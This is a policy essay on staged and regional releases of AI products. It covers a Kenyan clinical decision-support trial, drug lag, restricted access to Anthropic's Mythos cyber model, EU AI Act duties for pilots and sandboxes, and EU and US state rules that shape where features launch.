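The reviewers saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping. Patients did not clearly do better. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that chance could explain. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it, which is another reason to want an independent test.

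The study did well on local benefit. Penda designed the tool with its own clinicians, around Kenyan treatment guidelines and the drugs and tests its clinics had. Korom and colleagues estimate that using the tool for all of Penda's 400,000 yearly visits would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 of them. Penda also had electronic records and an established system for reporting safety problems, which were good reasons besides low cost to run the study there. A Kenyan ethics committee, the health ministry, the national digital health agency and Nairobi County approved the study.

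The study's handling of consent was weaker. The ethics committee did not require patients to consent to this study specifically, because the rollout would have given them the same care anyway and the researchers used only routine data without names. Patients had signed a general form allowing research on such data, and the analysis excluded the 22% of eligible visits without that agreement. But the form covered the use of records, not whether patients minded an AI system checking their clinician's work.

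Another difficulty is that in the comparison group, the tool ran silently and recorded warnings that nobody saw. One young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which the tool had raised several red alerts. Acting on them might have prevented the death. Without the study, the clinician would have had no warning either, and nobody yet knew whether the tool helped. But once a company is recording warnings about living patients, it should consider having a doctor check the most serious ones each day, even if that slightly weakens the comparison. An infant also died in the group with the tool, early on, when clinicians couldn't reliably see its red alerts.

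Four days after the study ended, a more independent trial of almost the same tool began at Penda, with money from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the results in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. When adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but chance could explain that too. Reviewers again gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. They judged 4.2% of 1,000 sampled red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and found no serious harm caused by the tool. The researchers caution that the trial was too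 small to rule out rare harms.

Kenya's medical device regulator had decided the tool was outside its remit, so much of the protection depended on the researchers. They set up an independent safety board, which reviewed the first 1,000 patients early and could recommend stopping the trial. They also told patients that an AI tool might assist their clinician and asked them, or a child's guardian, for written consent. Of 10,913 eligible patients, 322 declined, or about 3%. Asking took staff time in 16 busy clinics, but an AI company could ask the same question on a screen at almost no cost.

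## What does a region lose by going last?

Arguments about fairness usually concern the people who get a product first. People who get it last avoid the faults the company has fixed by then, but they go without the product while they wait.

For most consumer features, a region loses little from a short wait. Economists who studied Italy's four-week ChatGPT ban found no convincing sign of a large fall in programmers' output. A longer wait increases the loss but adds no protection once the company has fixed the early faults. Suppose a shopping agent saves each user $10 a month, but its first version has a fault that costs the average user $30 before the company fixes it in the second month. A region that starts two months late avoids the $30 loss and misses $20 in savings, while one that starts six months late avoids the same $30 but misses $60.

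A region that gets a feature late also has less influence over its design. If an agent's first users pay by card, the company will build it around cards. By the time the agent reaches a country where people prefer bank transfers, shops elsewhere may have connected their own software to it, and the company will be reluctant to change how it works.

### What late medicines cost and prevent

The best measurements of the harm from waiting come from medicine, where "drug lag" is the delay between a drug's arrival in one country and another. In a 2020 study, the Dutch health economist Carin Uyl-de Groot and colleagues looked at 12 cancer drugs in 28 European countries. European approval came an average of 242 days after American approval, and patients in many countries then waited much longer. Patients may have lost more than 30,000 years of life because of late access to just two of the drugs,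 ipilimumab for skin cancer and abiraterone for prostate cancer. That estimate depends on the drugs working about as well in ordinary hospitals as in trials, but even half that loss would be large.

Delay can also protect a country from serious harm. A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. When an American company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, found the safety evidence inadequate. She kept asking for more until November 1961, when the German company withdrew the drug because doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, some of them because the American company had given doctors the unapproved drug to try on patients.

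The delay protected Americans because it lasted until doctors elsewhere had discovered the harm, which took four years. If Kelsey had approved thalidomide after six months, the earlier German launch would have given American women almost no protection. Trials had already shown that the cancer drugs extended patients' lives, so European patients had much less to gain from waiting.

### Claude Mythos Preview

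On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It would instead give access to members of a new programme, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The programme's 11 launch partners were all American and included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

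Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anyone with the model could use it to look for such flaws and attack computers that still had them.

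The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview and published its results within a week. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished this attack, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the institute couldn't say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

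EU authorities had no such access. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* summarises Politico's interviews with officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was discussing Mythos with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by mid-May the European Commission, the EU's executive, had held four or five meetings with the company without getting access.

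The UK's advantage came partly from being better prepared. Its institute had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models. The Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but was struggling to fill important posts as recently as the previous autumn. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and suggested that Anthropic might be choosing the best testers while limiting leaks and bureaucracy. That would be a sensible way to choose who evaluates a model, but a bank needs access so that it can search its own systems for flaws.

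### Europe's banks and the White House

Several large American banks could soon do this. In April, a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail said that European banks would get access to Anthropic's Mythos within days or weeks, after security checks. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have the model "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Michael Theurer, the central bank's chief supervisor, warned that European banks would be defenceless against a new kind of cyberattack without it. It-daily's *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that he wanted European governments to press Anthropic or the Trump administration for access.

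British banks also lacked access, even though a British institute had tested the model. Harriet Rees, whom the UK finance ministry had appointed to promote AI in banking, told Reuters that Britain needed its own AI models and infrastructure to avoid relying fully on American technology. Location wasn't the only factor, though. Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic* reports that Japan gained access while the euro area's banks were still waiting.

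Anthropic was not entirely free to choose who got access to Mythos. At the end of April, an unnamed official said the White House opposed the company's plan to add about 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The objections concerned security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. A shortage of computing capacity could justify limiting the number of organisations, but it doesn't explain which ones to include, since a bank in Milan needs no more capacity than a bank in Chicago.

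On 7 May OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own model for security work, and four days later it offered access to EU bodies, governments and businesses. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said AI companies should not be "the sole arbiters of cyber safety". OpenAI stood to win customers and goodwill from its rival's refusal, but the offer was still useful. According to Raconteur, Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA were among the European companies already using GPT-5.5, which the UK institute thought might be the strongest model it had tested. For those companies, the gap was probably closer to one month than to the five months the EU's own cybersecurity agency would wait for Mythos.

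OpenAI's offer also weakened the case for keeping Mythos Preview from European banks. Anthropic could still stop its own model from leaking. But once dozens of European companies had something comparable, excluding the rest did less to keep the capability scarce.

In July the European Central Bank told banks to close AI-related gaps in their cybersecurity by 31 October. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reports that the order also covered the European units of American banks. A European bank outside Glasswing therefore had the same deadline as the European arm of JPMorganChase, which had been in the programme since April.

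### ENISA's wait

At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, become the first EU body to join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company said that discussions with existing partners and the US government had informed the expansion. So the early members and the US government had helped to shape the programme while the EU was still trying to join it.

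ENISA and Anthropic still had to agree on terms. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that one question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. ENISA had good reason to take its time over that, because a record of an agency's unfixed flaws would be valuable to an attacker. Then, on 12 June, a US export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Constantin's (2026) *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview. ENISA had been offered access but did not yet have it.

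On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after selected partners got it and five months after the first companies got Mythos Preview. ENISA could use it only for defence and did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to an EU spokesman cited in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

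The European Commission did not want to negotiate like this for every model. In July it had published its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, which promises a standard framework for secure access to advanced models and a platform where hospitals, banks and energy companies can test AI tools safely. The plan can make the EU a better-prepared partner, but it can't oblige the US government to let an American company share a model. In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's invitations with a programme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1.

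### Was the small group justified?

Anthropic had good reasons to start small. It said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, so a stolen password at one member could have given a criminal access to it. If each member independently had a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 22% with 50 members and 63% with 200.

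The early members also fixed software that people use worldwide. In its report of 22 May, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and users in Europe got those fixes as well as users in America. Such shared fixes are the best answer to the complaint that Glasswing left Europe undefended, because European banks run a lot of the same software as American ones.

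More members might also have found flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software and that maintainers had fixed 75. Its count probably missed some fixes, and many of the reports were recent, but several maintainers had told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down.

That is a reason to limit searches for flaws in shared software, but it doesn't apply to a bank searching its own. Anthropic reports that customers using one of its publicly available models fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. A European bank could have done the same with Mythos Preview for an ageing payment system that nobody at Microsoft or Mozilla was going to fix.

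Security fixes can temporarily put outsiders at greater risk. When a company publishes one, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. A Glasswing member with early warning can prepare for this, while a hospital outside the programme may need weeks to test the update before installing it.

The harder objection is about who made the choice. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio both told Politico they were concerned that private companies were making such decisions. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, points out in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) that early access went to companies that were already large, and asks who counts as a defender. Anthropic later explained its choices by estimating that, for most of the organisations it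 added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Counting the people at risk is a fairer test than nationality, and by that test some of Europe's largest banks had a good claim to early access. But it puts small countries at a disadvantage. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, so even an attack that cut off electricity to the whole country would affect far fewer than 100 million. It would have been fairer to also consider what share of a country's people depended on an organisation and whether they had any alternative.

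Anthropic was right to begin with the companies whose software runs on most of the world's computers. The case for limiting access to that small group weakened over the following weeks, as those companies gained a head start and OpenAI offered a comparable model in Europe. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. If the shorter estimate was right, a defender that joined in September had already lost three of the six months.

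### When early access is protection

Going last makes a region safer when waiting keeps the danger away, as it does for most consumer features. Someone in Belgium who can't get a new companion chatbot can't become dependent on it, and is safer waiting until the company has found the worst faults. But going without Mythos doesn't protect a Belgian bank, because criminals with a similar model could attack it from anywhere, and the bank would have had less time to prepare. When a capability helps both attackers and defenders, a region is safer getting it early, provided it goes to people who will use it for defence.

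One product can need both approaches. A company with an agent that makes payments could release it to the public in one region first, but let bank fraud teams in the waiting countries study it before that launch. The banks' customers might not get the agent for another year, but scammers in the first region could use it against them immediately.

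## How does EU law treat a staged release?

Suppose an American lab builds a shopping agent on its own frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). It launches the agent in the United States in January 2027, runs a pilot in Estonia in April, and opens the agent to the rest of the EU in July. Under the EU's AI Act, most of the lab's duties begin with the Estonian pilot, even though an engineer would call it a small intermediate stage. The July expansion adds few new duties.

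The AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems, such as the agent, and the general-purpose models on which companies build them. Lawmakers amended it in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together. The best-known European delays involve other laws, though. Meta held back its AI assistant because of data protection law, and Apple blames competition law for the absence of its new Siri.

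### January: only Americans can use the agent

The Act applies to any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the market in the Union, wherever the company has its headquarters. A launch only in the United States doesn't place the product on the Union market. Some Europeans will still get access through virtual private networks, but EU product law treats an online offer as reaching the Union only if the seller aims it at people there. A lab is probably safe if it blocks European addresses and refuses European payment cards, but not if it knowingly accepts thousands of German subscribers.

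The Act also covers foreign companies that provide or use an AI system if somebody uses its output in the EU. For example, if a recruitment agency in Boston has the agent rank candidates for a job in Madrid, the agency and the lab could both have duties under the Act, although nobody in Spain has access to the agent. The Act's preamble narrows this to output that the foreign company intends for use in the EU, so the lab probably wouldn't acquire duties just because an American user emailed the agent's output to someone in Rome.

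The Act exempts research, testing and development until a product reaches the market. Engineers in the lab's Dublin office can therefore look for faults in the agent without complying with the Act. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which means a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation to collect data and check whether a system meets the Act's requirements. It also doesn't cover Dublin staff using the agent to buy the office's furniture, because the Act treats that as "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union. A separate exemption for systems developed and used solely for scientific research wouldn't help a company selling a shopping agent.

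A lab may have to notify the European Commission about a model even before the American launch. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so presents a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a product on the EU market, so a lab with no European plans has no duty to notify. But a lab that already intends to launch in Estonia should probably notify the Commission during training, months before releasing the model anywhere.

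### April: a pilot in Estonia

A company places a product on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. There is no minimum number of users, and the 27 member states count as one market. A free pilot for 500 people in Tallinn therefore counts as placing the product on the EU market, even if the company calls it a beta.

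From the first Estonian user, the lab must design the agent so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That includes people who never chose to use the agent, such as a shopkeeper it phones. The lab must also put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video the agent generates. It needs an authorised representative in the EU, documentation of how it trained and tested the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training material. The lab has further duties because of the model's systemic risk.

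In July the same duties continue in 26 more countries:

| Step | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| January: United States | None for the agent, unless someone uses its output in the EU. A lab that plans a European release must notify the Commission once its model meets the systemic-risk condition |
| April: Estonia | All the duties for the agent and the model |
| July: the rest of the EU | The same duties, with updated documents |

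However, other laws can apply once the audience grows. If the agent became part of a search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, the Commission could designate that search engine under the Digital Services Act. The company would then have to assess its risks every year, and again before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

The lab also can't get a more lenient AI regulator by choosing Estonia over France. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The AI Office would therefore supervise the lab's agent in every member state, whereas Uber could escape California's rules by moving to Arizona. National authorities still supervise some systems, including those in critical infrastructure and some that banks provide. They also supervise companies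 that build on somebody else's model, such as an Estonian start-up that puts the lab's model in its own app, unless the app is part of a very large platform or search engine.

The 2018 geo-blocking regulation also complicates a pilot in one member state. It bars traders from turning away customers from other member states because of where they live, and it covers many paid online services. A paid pilot open only to people living in Estonia could violate it. The lab would face less legal risk if it invited a fixed number of testers.

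The Act lets a single country go first in an emergency. A national authority can authorise a high-risk system on its own territory before the usual checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. The other member states and the Commission then have 15 days to object. Portugal, for example, could start using a new wildfire-prediction system a summer early, but a company couldn't use this exception to release a shopping agent.

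### Testing without entering the market

The Act offers two ways to try a system on real people without placing it on the market. A company can run a real-world test under Article 60 or join a regulatory sandbox under Article 57, in which an authority supervises the trial.

Article 60 covers only high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, policing, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. Others are safety components of products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts, and the Omnibus extended Article 60 to these. For cars, aircraft and machinery, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests, but the state must first give the Commission its rules.

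So the lab could use Article 60 to test a tool for screening job applicants in Estonia without placing it on the EU market, but it couldn't do the same with its shopping agent, which would probably do less damage. This has some logic, because companies must meet heavy requirements before selling a high-risk system, and a real-world test helps them find out whether they do. A shopping agent carries lighter duties, so it is easier to place on the market. But a company that wants a cautious trial of an ordinary chatbot gets no legal benefit from keeping the trial small.

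To test the hiring tool, the lab would first send the Estonian authority a plan describing the test's aims, methods, duration, place and participants. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the lab may treat the plan as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, unless national law rules out approval by silence. This keeps a slow authority from blocking a useful test, but an overworked one could let a test go ahead without examining the plan. The lab must also register the test, have a legal representative in the EU, and put safeguards in place before it sends test data home to the United States.

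The test can last up to six months, and the lab can extend it by another six if it first notifies the authority and explains why. Even a year is too short to detect slow effects, such as a tool changing who chooses to apply. It would also have been too short to reveal the worst of the dengue vaccine's risk, which peaked in the third year.

Applicants must also give informed consent. Article 61, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in part, requires the lab to date and document each person's consent and give them a copy. The lab must tell people how to ask it to reverse or disregard the tool's decisions. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and have their personal data deleted. Police trials can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided the test doesn't harm the people in it. These requirements for applicants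 are stricter than the implied consent that WHO relied on in the malaria pilots. Because applicants must agree to take part, the lab would learn only about people willing to let an AI tool judge them.

The lab can test a system only if people can effectively reverse and disregard its output. An employer can reconsider a rejected applicant while the job is open, but not after someone else has started work. The lab would therefore have to hold each decision until a person had checked it. It would struggle to meet this condition with an agent that sends payments or emails, even if Article 60 covered such agents.

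If a serious incident occurs, the lab must report it and reduce the danger immediately. If it can't reduce the danger, it must suspend or end the test. The authority can inspect without warning. The lab is also liable under ordinary law for any damage it causes. Ordinary liability law applied to Uber in Arizona too, but the state didn't review the company's test plans before its cars went on the road.

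A regulatory sandbox is more flexible. The company and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing an innovative system for a limited time, possibly with members of the public. The system doesn't have to be high-risk, so the shopping agent could qualify. Afterwards the authority writes an exit report on the results and lessons, which the company can use to help show that it complies with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI*. A company that follows the plan in good faith is also protected from fines under the Act, though it is still liable for any harm to others.

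Inside a sandbox, the authority can also waive Article 60's time limit. Read literally, the Act lets the authority waive the condition that protects children and disabled people too, though such a waiver would be hard to justify.

The sandbox may come too late for the lab in this example, which wants to begin in April. The Omnibus extended the deadline for member states to open one by a year, to 2 August 2027. The AI Office, which would supervise the lab's agent, may open its own sandbox but doesn't have to, and smaller companies would get priority in it. It's unclear whether a sandbox trial would keep the underlying model off the market, because the Act's definition of real-world testing mentions only systems.

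### What the most capable models require

A lab whose model presents a systemic risk has four extra duties under Article 55. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model from theft and attack.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. Under the Omnibus, providers can rely on the code to show compliance if the Commission finds it adequate, but signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied.

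The code's safety chapter gives staged access as an example of a safety measure. A company can start with vetted API users, widen access as its monitoring produces results, and hold back downloadable weights at first. The code doesn't require staged access, and its examples vary access by who the users are and what they get, without mentioning countries. The lab could still cite its American launch as a form of staging, but to be convincing, it would need to show that what it learned in January and February influenced what it released in April.

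Signatories must also write a safety report on each such model before placing it on the market. The report covers the risks, the test results and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office must have it by the time of release, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish the rest within 15 business days. For the shopping agent, the deadline is the April pilot. The lab doesn't need the AI Office's approval and can launch the same day it submits the report.

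The Act doesn't explicitly allow evidence from American users to support this assessment, but nothing in Article 55 limits a lab to European evidence. When the first report is due, nobody in the EU has used the model yet, so any evidence from its public use has to come from elsewhere. It would be strange for the AI Office to reject three months of American incident reports and accept only laboratory tests.

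That evidence can't resolve every question, because the law concerns risks in the EU. If millions of Americans failed to get instructions for a biological weapon from the model, that is useful evidence that a German would fail too, but much weaker evidence about whether the model would help somebody spread false voting information in Hungarian. The lab could list its risks, mark which ones probably depend on language, law or local institutions, and test those separately before April.

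The Act is more explicit about high-risk systems. The data used to train and test them must reflect the place and setting where people will use them. A hiring tool tested only on American CVs would have trouble meeting that standard in Estonia.

These duties begin when a model enters the EU market, so if a lab releases a model in Europe last, the AI Office can have little power to demand evidence during the first months of use elsewhere, when there may be most to learn. That may be one reason the office struggled to get access to Claude Mythos Preview.

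### The timetable in December 2026

The EU is introducing the Act itself in stages:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans on particular uses of AI, such as some forms of manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, wider real-world testing, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
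| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content for systems already on the market before August, and a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for national sandboxes, and for models released before August 2025 to comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools |
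| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Omnibus postponed the last two dates because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for hiring tools had been due in August 2026. The Baltic law firm Cobalt warns that the Omnibus did not postpone the transparency duties. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the wider testing rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

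The new ban limits how much a company can rely on a pilot to find problems. It applies to systems built to create such images and to any system that can foreseeably create them and lacks reasonable safeguards. An image generator piloted in Estonia must therefore have those safeguards from the first day. The company must then correct any misuse it sees or hears about.

The postponement also gives companies a strange incentive to start selling high-risk systems in the EU before the requirements begin. A system lawfully placed on the EU market before then doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's preamble, placing one unit on the market is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. The lab could sell its hiring tool to one employer in Tallinn in November 2027, then sell it across the EU in 2028 without meeting the new requirements.

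If the Tallinn employer then discovered a serious fault, the lab could lose that exemption by redesigning the system. The law therefore gives the lab a reason to choose a small fix over a thorough one. The word "unit" suits a machine better than a hosted service that its developer updates every week, and it's unclear how many small updates add up to a significant change. Even exempt systems must comply by August 2030 if they are meant for public authorities, and the bans apply to every system regardless of age.

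If the provider of a general-purpose model breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect offices, demand access to the software and make a company's promises legally binding. A company that ignores the AI Office's orders risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The AI Office must notify a country's authority before restricting a system there, so the law allows a product to be withdrawn from one member state while it stays available in others.

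### Meta AI and data protection

The AI Act leaves the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in force. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, and it makes no exception for small pilots. It can also apply before a European launch. A company that trains a model on Europeans' posts needs a legal basis for doing so, even if it plans to offer the product only in the United States.

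Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in September 2023. In June 2024, after a request from Ireland's data protection authority, it paused plans to train its models on public posts by adults in Europe and said it couldn't offer Meta AI there for the time being. The assistant arrived in 41 European countries in March 2025 with text chat only, without the image creation and editing available to Americans. Meta said it hadn't trained the models behind this version on European users' data. It began training on that data two months later, after giving people a way to object.

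The delay gave European users a chance to refuse before Meta used their posts. They got that chance because a regulator objected, and it had little to do with the 18 months that Americans had spent with the assistant. Meta's reduced version resembled a staged release because it left out features that might cause more legal trouble. Text chat would have been a sensible place to start if Meta had also wanted to learn whether the assistant harmed Europeans.

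Data protection law also explains why Italy could act alone in blocking ChatGPT in 2023. When a company has its main European office in one member state, that country's authority normally takes the lead, which is why Meta deals with Ireland. OpenAI had no such office, so each national authority could act for itself. A lab that opens such an office in Dublin before its Estonian pilot will deal mainly with the Irish data protection authority, while a lab without one could have to deal with authorities in all 27 member states.

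### Apple's Siri and competition law

Apple presented its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026 and said that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it later that year, when other users would. Stan (2026) reported in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple gave no date for a European release. Apple had also kept an earlier set of AI features from iPhones in the EU until spring 2025.

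Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Chan (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*. Apple said the Commission's "extreme interpretation" would force it to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections. It also said it had designed a solution and planned to introduce it gradually over 18 months, but that the Commission had rejected its proposals. According to Constantin, one of these was an intermediary layer, presumably software between rival assistants and the phone.

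The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA stops a company from introducing new products. He said Apple had not tried to find a compliant solution and had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. According to Reuters' *Apple failed to make its AI tool to comply to EU regulations* (2026), the Commission also said Apple had asked to be excused from its duty to make Siri AI work with rivals' products. Regnier compared the Commission to a police officer, who wouldn't exempt a driver from the speed limit, and objected that other assistants would not have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users during those 18 months.

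The two accounts may describe the same offer. If Apple wanted to launch Siri AI immediately and open the iPhone to other assistants over the following 18 months, it could call that a gradual rollout while the Commission called it an exemption. This is a guess, because neither side has published the proposal, but it would explain why both mention the same period.

Apple's safety argument deserves some weight. An assistant that can read messages and operate apps could do a lot of damage if a careless or dishonest company ran it, and introducing such access gradually would let Apple find weaknesses while few people were exposed. But the same reasoning applies to Siri AI, which is new and would have similar access on very many phones. Apple could have offered to introduce its own assistant on the same schedule as its rivals', perhaps starting with access to calendars and adding messages once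 that had gone well. The DMA requires equal treatment and sets no minimum speed for new features, so the Commission would have found that plan much harder to reject.

Google hasn't said why it withheld Gemini Spark, which makes its case harder to judge. Constantin noted that Google would soon have to let rival assistants on Android phones match its own. That DMA requirement could have made Google hesitate in the EU, but it doesn't apply in Switzerland or the UK, where Spark was also unavailable.

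## How do US state and federal rules shape where a feature appears?

AI rules differ much more from place to place in the US than in the EU, where a company that pilots an AI agent in Estonia takes on nearly the same AI Act duties as one that launches in all 27 member states. Utah has agreed to let an AI system renew prescriptions, while Illinois forbids companies from advertising an AI therapist. State laws can drive a feature out of the state, attach duties to its release, or allow a trial that would otherwise be illegal. The federal government wants fewer of these differences, and in June 2026 it also began to influence which customers get a new model first.

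### Features that stop at a state line

In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence" (quoted by the think tank AEI), unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban took effect immediately, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Baker Donelson's *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health*.

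Ash, an app that called itself the first AI designed for therapy, stopped letting people in Illinois set up profiles, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). Its makers urged people there to email their legislators. They complained that the state's law had banned apps like Ash but left unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm", according to Fortune (2025).

The complaint has some merit, because the law covers services that companies offer as therapy, so somebody in Chicago who can't use Ash can still describe their depression to a general-purpose chatbot. Whether the ban made people safer depends on what Ash's would-be users did instead, and finding that out would require asking them. The ban probably helped those who found a human therapist, but it may have harmed those who turned to a chatbot that nobody had designed for people in distress.

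Companies have also kept face-scanning features out of Illinois and Texas. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting the geometry of their face, and people can sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. In Texas, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Google left out both states in 2018 when its arts app began matching selfies with museum portraits. Meta switched off face-altering filters in both in 2022, though it maintained that the filters didn't identify anyone. Amazon left out both states when its Ring doorbells began recognising familiar visitors in December 2025.

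Amazon's doorbell is the clearest example of how a state law can protect people who aren't users. Amazon can easily ask a doorbell's owner for consent, but it can't easily ask every courier who walks up to the door. A staged rollout would have limited how many couriers the doorbells scanned, but those couriers still would have had no choice. However, a company that withholds a feature from Illinois learns nothing there about how to ask for consent.

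### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require companies to publish safety information and report serious incidents but let them launch where they like. Their main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

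| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 also requires a company to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. The report covers topics such as intended uses and supported languages, and large companies must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an authority within 24 hours.

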